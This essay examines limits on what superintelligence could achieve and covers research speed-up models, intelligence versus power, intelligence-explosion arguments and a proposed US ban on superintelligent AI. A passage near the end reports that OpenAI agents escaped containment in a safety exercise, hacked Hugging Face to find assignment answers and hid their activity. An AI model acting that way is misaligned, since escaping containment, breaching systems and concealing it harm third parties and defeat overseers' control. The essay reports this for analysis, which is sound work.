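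Some problems have been proved to be hard without relying on any unproved assumption. For example, in a version of chess played on ever larger boards, the number of steps needed to compute perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. But a good approximation is often enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that a superintelligence won't be able to play provably perfect chess, and that this hardly matters, because programs already play superbly without searching every possible game.

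Showing that something is out of reach in practice requires proving that even a good approximation is hard to find. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists know much less about how hard approximation is. For many problems, finding a shortcut and running it may be the only way to learn how good a shortcut can be. In some tasks, such as code-breaking, a nearly right answer is no use, because a key with a few wrong digits usually reveals nothing. Yet nobody has proved that the public-key encryption in common use is hard to break.

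### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and measuring them a million times as precisely would extend it by about 40. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the example of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. He expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could usually predict their paths only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

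Chaos limits long-range prediction more than it limits control. Nobody can predict next month's gusts, but an autopilot can keep an aircraft level by correcting small errors many times a second. Averages can also be predictable when details aren't. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but can say that July will be warmer than January.

### Missing information

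Some questions have no answer in the available data, however well anyone reasons. Economists call this an identification problem when collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, the economists who wrote *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use an American election poll from May 2024 as an example. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people the pollsters approached responded, and 54.4 percent of those who did supported Donald Trump. If *m* is support among those who responded and *r* is the response rate, support among everyone lies between

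*mr* and *mr* + (1 − *r*).

Trump's support in this poll could be anywhere from 0.7 percent, if nobody who ignored the poll supported him, to 99.4 percent, if everybody who ignored it did. Contacting a million times as many people would leave this range just as wide unless a larger share of them responded.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption or a different kind of data. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond have the same views as similar people who do, which gives a single figure of 54.4 percent. If they instead assume that the two groups could differ by up to 5 points, the range is about 49.5 to 59.3 percent. The poll can't show which assumption is right.

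Medicine has a harder version of this problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the treatment she didn't get. Suppose a perfect trial with unlimited patients finds that half of them recover on a drug and half recover on a placebo. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure the half who would have stayed ill without it and prevent the other half from recovering. Both explanations fit the recovery rates, so a superintelligence with only those rates couldn't tell which was true, though it might be able to invent a blood test to find out.

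Dominitz and Manski also doubt that current kinds of AI will become better than people at choosing credible assumptions, but they have less evidence for this. They found that machine-learning researchers mostly fill gaps in data by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones, but didn't test how well a language model reasons about who ignores pollsters. A capable system could also look for other data, such as election results that show how wrong earlier polls were. Dominitz and Manski accept that a new approach to AI might succeed in a way nobody can currently imagine.

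Amodei notes that particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He suspects that superintelligence wouldn't help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was much more optimistic in 2008 about how much could be learned from a little data. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Even if that is true, it could not confirm the theory from the video, because Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect.

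Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on a vast amount of text that contains only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. They think such a model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. That seems right, but it would also lack relevant measurements. One of the first signs that Newton's theory was wrong was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers didn't notice until 1859. The model's failure therefore wouldn't show whether it needed better ideas or better evidence.

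For any evidence there is a best possible guess, and a mind that already makes it can't guess better by becoming smarter. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, someone who always guesses heads will be right 60 percent of the time, and nobody can beat that without knowing more about each toss. François Chollet thinks intelligence in general has a similar limit. The blog Noahpinion quotes him comparing increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, since a nearly spherical ball can't get much rounder.

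A ball can't get rounder than a perfect sphere, and comparing intelligence to roundness fits a coin toss, which more intelligence can't help predict. But the comparison doesn't show how close people are to the limit on other problems. In mathematics, people already had all the necessary information, yet AI systems found proofs in 2026 that people had missed for decades.

### When thinking is not the slow part

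Even when an experiment can answer a question, a fast thinker may have to wait for the result. Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra workers can speed up a job, also applies to faster thinking. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which nine are thinking and one is waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the nine years shrink to about five weeks, but the experiments still take a year, so the whole project goes only about 9 times as fast.

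| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once thinking is fast, making it even faster speeds up a project very little unless nearly all of the project is thinking. This is one reason to expect AI to transform mathematics sooner than medicine.

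Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He borrows the idea from economics. Research gains little from more intelligence when it lacks something else it needs, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Besides physical laws, the limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, and human constraints such as laws and habits.

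He still expects very high returns to intelligence in biology. He predicts that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies, could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical that it could fit a century into a single year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

Amodei argues that skill, not equipment, limits the most important discoveries in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes with little money, and many could have come years earlier. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from an immune system in bacteria. He says people had known about this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

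This example is weaker than he suggests. Researchers noticed the strange repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody proposed that they were part of an immune system until around 2005, and an experiment confirmed it in 2007. Scientists first showed in 2012 that they could program the system to cut chosen DNA. Better thinkers might have guessed the function of the sequences sooner, but researchers spent much of those 25 years finding out what the sequences did.

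### How much could superintelligence speed up research?

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into an economic model. He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, in which the weakest tasks hold back the rest. In his main example, a third of the research budget goes to machines and other non-labour costs. He asks what would happen if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they do.

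| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Speed of progress, compared with now |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

If machines take over none of people's tasks, even infinite ability at the tasks they already do would only slightly more than double the rate of progress. This estimate is generous because it counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

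In this model, the share of research tasks a system can do matters more than how well it does its best ones. A system that replaced people in 80 percent of their research tasks and made machine work only 10 times as productive would speed up progress almost tenfold. An AI that is very good at some tasks and poor at others might therefore contribute much less than its best results suggest.

Jones's figures are higher than Amdahl's law alone would give because he assumes laboratories can move money between tasks. When the machine tasks become free, the whole budget can go to people, who can then do 1.5 times as much. Without this shift in spending, the first figure in the table would be 1.5 instead of 2.25. Extra money can pay for more technicians but can't make a mouse age faster, so the table is probably too optimistic for fields where the main obstacle is waiting.

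The results also depend on how badly weak tasks hold back strong ones. Jones relies partly on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which measured how the abilities of people on a team combine, not how people combine with machines. He also argues persuasively from history that his computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced anywhere near as dramatically. But computers took over only a few of an economist's tasks. A superintelligence would by definition be able to do nearly all the cognitive ones, which would put it towards the bottom of the table in any field that needs few experiments.

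### Producing ideas and checking them

If AI speeds up one stage of research, the other stages take up a larger share of the total time. If a laboratory can produce ten times as many hypotheses, for example, testing them may become the bottleneck. The biggest question Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) raises for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

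More scientific output doesn't guarantee more progress, and speeding up the wrong stage of research could even do harm. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* (2025) says that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by any available measure, stayed constant or slowed. It compares using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrinks by nearly 5 percent. The scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, and a superintelligence might choose topics better than today's tools do.

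Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the usual rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company could start 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours or weeks, so research could get much harder without slowing down. They add that this works only for the thinking part of research, since the copies still need experimental results.

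### Fewer and better experiments

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed plan for a project, but a better thinker can change the plan. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, and each test takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time would take nearly ten years on average. A smarter method is to test a mixture of half the samples, then repeat with whichever half contains the contaminated one. This takes ten tests, or ten weeks.

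An even better method needs only one week. Number the samples from 0 to 999, write each number as ten binary digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a week, the ten results give the binary digits of the contaminated sample's number.

No amount of intelligence could reliably do this with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Nor could it get the answer in less than a week without a faster test. Better thinking cut the time from ten years to a week, but the information each test provides and the time it takes limit any further gain.

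Amodei thinks AI could improve real experiments by learning more from each round or by finding a way to use cells in a dish instead of live animals. He also says many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well.

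In his view, these limits hold at first, but intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around many of them. This is a good answer to anyone who estimates the time to a cure by multiplying the length of today's experiments by the number needed. It is less convincing where nobody has a substitute for waiting. A trial of a drug that slows ageing could take decades unless researchers find a reliable early sign that the drug is working, and proving the sign reliable might itself take decades.

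### Intelligence and power

Many goals depend on other people, and it isn't obvious that a smarter system would get them to do what it needs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power.

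Patel's definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but we can use theirs to answer the objection. It compares agents in the same environments, and a president and a plumber are in very different ones. Someone's power mostly shows how good their position is in one situation, so to find out whether Trump is more intelligent than a particular plumber, we would have to see how each did as president, as a plumber and in thousands of other situations.

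Patel's main argument, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He thinks people who worry about superintelligence instead picture the world as a game like Go or Diplomacy, in which the best strategist wins. But Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate, and physicists don't run the world despite their intelligence. Training AI to be very good at jobs like coding may therefore do little to make it powerful.

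Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who built some of the first high-pressure steam engines, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a country's average test score predicts its success better than a person's score predicts her income. That comparison is hard to interpret, since richer countries have better schools and health care, which raise test scores. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect one AI to outwit the world.

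Other traits can matter a great deal without making intelligence unimportant. One reader made this point in reply by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Suppose power and intelligence correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve. People five standard deviations above the mean in power will then average only 2.5 above the mean in intelligence. Someone at that level is smarter than over 99 percent of people, but about 50 million people would still be smarter. So the fact that the world's rulers aren't its best physicists is only weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help people gain power.

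In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that AI's impact depends on its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than on its intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors did tens of thousands of years ago, but far more power, because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI policy should concentrate on stopping capable systems from gaining power, for example by limiting what those systems can access.

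Ability and power are different, and people can control one without controlling the other. But technology comes from intelligence. Comparing people now with people 50,000 years ago holds the brain fixed, so it can't show what a better brain would add.

A capable enough system can also gain access without anyone's permission. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. The flaws could give someone already using a computer more control over it than they were meant to have. A skilled enough intruder can take authority on a computer, which is much harder to do in a government.

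Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about in 2020, is a case in between. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and no authority over anyone who lived there, and within three years he had captured the Aztec capital. He needed tens of thousands of local allies to do it, as Patel could point out, and smallpox did much of the damage. But Cortés won those allies over quickly after he arrived, partly by exploiting their grievances against the Aztecs, so power can depend on cooperation and still go to a newcomer who is good at getting it.

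### Persuasion and authority

If power depends on cooperation, an AI's power depends heavily on how well it can persuade people. Conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views, but persuading people to act against their own interests is harder because they have something to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at this.

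Changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting them to follow orders. A general who finds a chatbot's argument convincing still won't give it command of his troops. Genewein and colleagues do see one way AI could be unusually good at organising people. Human leaders need layers of managers because they can talk to only a few people at a time, while an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

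People can choose to give AI authority, so it may not need to win that authority by persuasion. If a company finds that an AI system makes better purchasing decisions than its managers, it has a good reason to let the system make those decisions, and its competitors then have a reason to do the same.

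## Which superintelligence forecasts depend on intelligence being one thing?

If minds can't be ranked on a single scale, some forecasts about superintelligence have no definite meaning, while others are unaffected. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thought the lack of such a scale undermined the whole idea of superhuman AI.

### Kelly's five claims

Kelly argued in 2017 that people who expect AI to overtake humanity make five assumptions without evidence. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of the essay on his own website, he answers them with five claims:

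- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
- People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either.
- Cost will limit how closely machines can imitate human thinking.
- No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
- Intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires.

The computer scientist Edward Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could exist even if all five claims were true, because a machine only has to outperform us, not think as we do. The cost of imitating a brain may therefore not matter. A limit on intelligence could also lie far above the human level. In mathematics, the AI proofs of 2026 make it very hard to believe that people are already at the maximum, a possibility Kelly raises. He is right that curing diseases and building better AI both take experiments,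 but that affects the speed of progress more than its eventual extent.

Most of Felten's reply addresses the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they beat him at all of them. In the same way, a machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than them, even if there were a hundred dimensions.

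Kelly's inference does hold when each side is better at something. He notes that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nearly any sensible weighting of abilities still puts people ahead of squirrels, but people and today's AI models are much more closely matched. In August 2026 the leading models were ahead of every human group on scientific questions and probably behind experts on abstract puzzles, so asking which is smarter makes sense only for a particular kind of work.

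One reader of Felten's post objected that nobody has an agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence, as they do for playing centre field. The objection is fair, but it matters less the further ahead of humans the machine is.

Kelly needs his further prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" to rule out superintelligence. He points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can outperform an average person at every physical task. The comparison is weak, because bolting a crane to a racing car makes both work worse, whereas a program can call another program when it needs one. Engineers do always face trade-offs, as Kelly also argues, but a system with far more computing power than a brain could make many compromises and still outperform people on every ability.

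Kelly admits he could be wrong, and puts the chance of a runaway AI above zero but very low. Felten is more persuasive about timing. He expects machines to pass people gradually, in one ability after another, if machine intelligence continues to consist of many abilities. In that case, a forecaster who gives a single date for "smarter than humans" has to say which abilities the date refers to.

### People and chimpanzees

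Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Kelly that intelligence isn't a simple quantity, but deny that this makes anyone safer. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they also accept that more computing power won't always produce intelligence and that intelligence won't always bring power. But they argue that people are far beyond chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

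This reply covers a case that Felten's doesn't, because people may not be better than chimpanzees at every ability. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was better than university students at remembering the positions of numerals shown on a screen for a fifth of a second. Other researchers later found that people could match him with practice. Even if they couldn't, people would still decide whether the chimpanzees' forest stays standing. That power depends on abilities such as making tools, planning and cooperating in large numbers, and a big enough lead in those outweighs being worse at remembering numerals.

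A machine therefore doesn't have to be better than people at everything to have great power over them. But the comparison with chimpanzees shows only that such a gap is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares use other arguments to address whether AI developers will create one, and how soon.

### Forecasts that extend a single line

Some forecasters rely on a single scale of intelligence, and the newsletter Notes from the Circus gives two examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and argued that extending straight trend lines was enough to predict AGI by 2027.

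If *I* is intelligence and *R* is resources, Altman's rule is

*I* = log *R*.

If intelligence *I* is the base-10 logarithm of resources *R*, every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. But someone else could measure intelligence by *J* = 10^*I*, which ranks every model in the same order. *J* equals *R*, so on this measure intelligence rises in direct proportion to resources. Altman's rule has no definite content until he says how he measures *I*.

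He adds that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If value grows faster than any exponential function of *I*, the two statements together imply that it grows faster than any fixed power of *R*, so each doubling of resources should eventually multiply the value by more than the last. For example, one doubling might double the value, a later one triple it, and one after that quadruple it. This is an extremely strong prediction about money that anyone can check without measuring intelligence, and it could be false even if AI kept improving.

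Aschenbrenner's school grades assume that models develop in the same order as children. As Notes from the Circus argues, grades work as a measure only if preschool and high school are points along one dimension, rather than stages in a series of changes that children happen to go through in order. GPT-4 didn't fit any grade. It passed the bar exam, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for storing long-term memories, which every preschooler can do.

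His forecast may be fairly accurate. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that no student could, and at least one commentator was calling the best model "almost" AGI for work on a computer. A single line can be a good guide to general progress as long as developers keep improving many abilities at once. But it doesn't show which abilities will lag behind, and those could determine when a model can replace a worker.

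### What an intelligence explosion needs

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seems to depend heavily on a single scale, because he starts with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. But most of its steps use only one ability:

1. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. Since people could design this machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than itself.
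3. The new machine is also a better designer, so it can do the same again.
4. The improvements don't shrink too much or take too long, so they add up to an explosion.
5. The machines that result are far better than people at other intellectual work too.

Steps 1 to 4 need only skill at AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* starts from the expectation that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task, including AI research, which is a stronger assumption than these steps need. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to do AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A system could start this process even if it were very bad at unrelated tasks, such as poetry and plumbing.

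Skill at AI research consists of several abilities, including writing code, choosing experiments and judging the results. Current models are much better at writing code than at designing experiments or judging research proposals. If AI research needs all of these abilities at once, weakness in one could hold the research back or keep people involved in it.

David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that the intelligence explosion argument could work without a single scale of intelligence. He described an ability, G, such as skill at AI research, that makes a system better at creating systems with still more G. To draw conclusions about another ability we care about, H, he added the assumption that enough growth in G also raises H.

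The link from G to H corresponds to Good's last step, and whether intelligence is one thing or many matters here. If all abilities have a common source, better AI researchers will produce systems that are better at everything. If the sources are separate, the researchers will have to work on persuasion, biology and strategy separately, using the data and feedback each requires. A million fast researchers could work on many abilities at once and might still succeed, but progress would be uneven.

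### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the earlier steps. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), he argues that an explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown instead:

- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
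- The slowest part of the process, such as running experiments, can hold back everything else.
- Chips can't keep shrinking forever, and building and powering them takes time and money.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and Go.

The last objection starts from much the same observation as Altman's logarithm, but Altman concludes that AI will transform the economy, while Thorstad concludes that intelligence won't explode. The objection also depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in odds, and it isn't clear which is the right measure of intelligence.

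A lot of AI progress doesn't need better chips, though the limits on chips are real. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, through better training methods, data and network designs. It argues that soon after AI can do all of this research, companies will be able to run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then be much faster than it is today, but it wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating.

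Whether it accelerates depends on a contest between two forces. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research. A simple model shows how this works. Let *Q* be the total research done so far and *A* the efficiency of AI software, which sets how much research the chips can do in a month. Then

*A* = *Q*ʳ and d*Q*/d*t* = *A*,

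where *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If *r* is 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months, though something else would stop the process well before then. If *r* is 0.5, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers improve, so growth slows, as Thorstad expects.

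This only partly answers his objection about ideas. An explosion can still happen if ideas get much harder to find, as long as *r* stays above 1, but nobody knows whether it will. The model also leaves out experiments. If AI researchers need large test runs and the number of chips is fixed, they will spend more and more of their time waiting for results. This is Thorstad's point about the slowest part of the process. Better software can reduce the computation each test run needs, but perhaps not fast enough. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle whether an explosion will happen, because one doubling is consistent with every row of the table.

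The model's main quantity is how much research a given set of chips can do, which is hard to estimate but well defined. The model contains no scale of intelligence. Thorstad is right that advocates of an intelligence explosion have to supply most of the evidence, but they don't have to show that intelligence is one thing.

### Forecasts that name an outcome

Other forecasters avoid the scale by predicting something observable. In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a very good record in forecasting contests) said 2047. They answered in April and May, before most of the year's big mathematical results.

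The question needs no weights because it requires AI to be ahead in every occupation, but this makes the answer depend on the occupation where AI takes longest to get ahead. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and by a certain year AI has a 99 percent chance of being ahead in each. If the chances are independent, AI has a 37 percent chance of being ahead in all of them. Progress in different occupations surely isn't independent, so the real figure would be higher, but AI could still be ahead in most occupations long before it is ahead in every one. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2030s could therefore accept both medians.

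Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI capable of speeding up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. The forecast depends mainly on research ability, together with enough robots and laboratories to test the ideas. It is less precise than the question about occupations, because people could disagree about how much progress counts as a century's worth.

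OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Notes from the Circus reports that the company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easy to check, but as the newsletter says, a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates, and a firm could earn $100 billion from a product that nobody would call a mind. Forecasts of outcomes are easier to test because they are no longer about intelligence, which is an improvement for most practical purposes.

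### How realists and pluralists see the risks

Beliefs about intelligence also affect which dangers people take seriously. Oldenburg and colleagues describe how realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity, and pluralists, who think it is many capacities, draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

| Evidence | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve at many tasks | They are approaching general intelligence | They have absorbed patterns for many separate tasks |
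| A model suddenly succeeds at a new task | A new ability has emerged | A pass mark made gradual progress look sudden |
| A model fails at planning or common sense | Engineers can add the missing part | The model works in a fundamentally different way |

When Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 in 2023, they took its success across many fields as a sign of early AGI. Melanie Mitchell had warned in 2021 against treating narrow successes as first steps towards general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

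According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to worry most about a superintelligent agent with goals of its own. They look for a general method of making AI safe, hoping that what works on a weak system will also work on a stronger one. Pluralists tend to worry about harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, job losses and misinformation, and want separate safeguards for each. Realists often want governments to regulate what a system can do, while pluralists want them to regulate what people use it for.

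These are tendencies and don't follow from either view. Someone can think that intelligence is a single capacity and that machines will need another century to match ours. A pluralist can believe that skill at designing viruses is unrelated to skill at chess, and fear virus design more for that reason, since a model could be good at it while seeming unimpressive elsewhere. Pluralists who argue from "there is no general intelligence" to "present harms matter most" also have to show that no single ability could cause a catastrophe.

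A law can mix the two approaches. Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulating by use, since it sorts most systems by where people deploy them. But the Act also has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Dangerous before superintelligent

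A system with uneven abilities can be dangerous long before it meets any definition of superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to an assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The agents needed to be good at hacking and coordination to do this, but they could have been bad at everything else.

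A system often needs many abilities to be useful but only one to be dangerous. An AI accountant has to be good at everything the job involves, so one serious weakness can make it useless. But if any one of six abilities could let a system cause a disaster, and the system has an independent 10 percent chance of acquiring each, the chance that it acquires at least one is 47 percent.

More ambitious harms need several abilities together. Taking over a country would require planning, money, persuasion and some control over physical things, and a system that was bad at one of these might fail. A weakness gives less protection if someone else can make up for it. A model that knows how to make a virus but can't do the laboratory work isn't much of a threat alone, but it could be if it worked with a person who has the laboratory skills and lacks the knowledge. We would miss that danger if we waited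 for a single system to surpass people at everything.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Politicians who want to ban superintelligence have to define it in law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an interview in which Sanders spoke of an intelligence that becomes "smarter than human beings" and escapes their control. The newspaper gave the bill little chance of passing, but the bill's definition would have to support criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

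Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would cover AGI, and arguably some existing chatbots. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever else it can do.

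The bill adds a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and a temporary pause on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each part requires regulators to establish something different.

| What the bill restricts | What regulators would have to establish | Does it need a list of domains? |
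|---|---|---|
| Systems that exceed people in most domains or tasks | How many domains there are, and who is ahead in each | Yes |
| Systems able to destroy or disempower humanity | What the system could do if it tried | No |
| Systems with a precursor characteristic | Whether the system has one particular ability | No |
| Advanced AI, until new rules exist | How much computation went into training | No |

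"Most domains" is a much lower standard than Bostrom's "virtually all", and whether a model meets it depends on how someone divides up the domains. Suppose a model is ahead of people in four domains out of ten, which isn't most. If a prosecutor divides each of those four into two, for example by splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry, the model is ahead in eight out of 14. A defence lawyer could divide the other six instead, so a prison sentence could depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Like Bostrom's, the wording also doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert.

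The ban on systems that could disempower humanity directly targets what people fear, without relying on the list. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to infer it from narrower tests.

The precursor characteristics are closer to what regulators can test. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

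Reason objects that today's AI already qualifies under the bill. The sponsors said when they introduced it that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The bill's text supports the objection, and some of the traits it lists cover even more of today's AI than the sponsors' examples do. Almost any capable chatbot can deceive people, since it can play a character who lies. The sponsors might answer that they also want to stop today's most advanced systems, but then the bill forbids much more than its title suggests.

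The list could be narrower without a scale of intelligence. It could specify how much help with a weapon is too much, or what share of AI research a system may do without people. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would target the one ability that Good's argument needs. It would still need a threshold, because the current bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Reason notes that people could argue about whether doubling the speed of progress, as METR estimates for Anthropic, counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Researchers can at least try to measure that speed.
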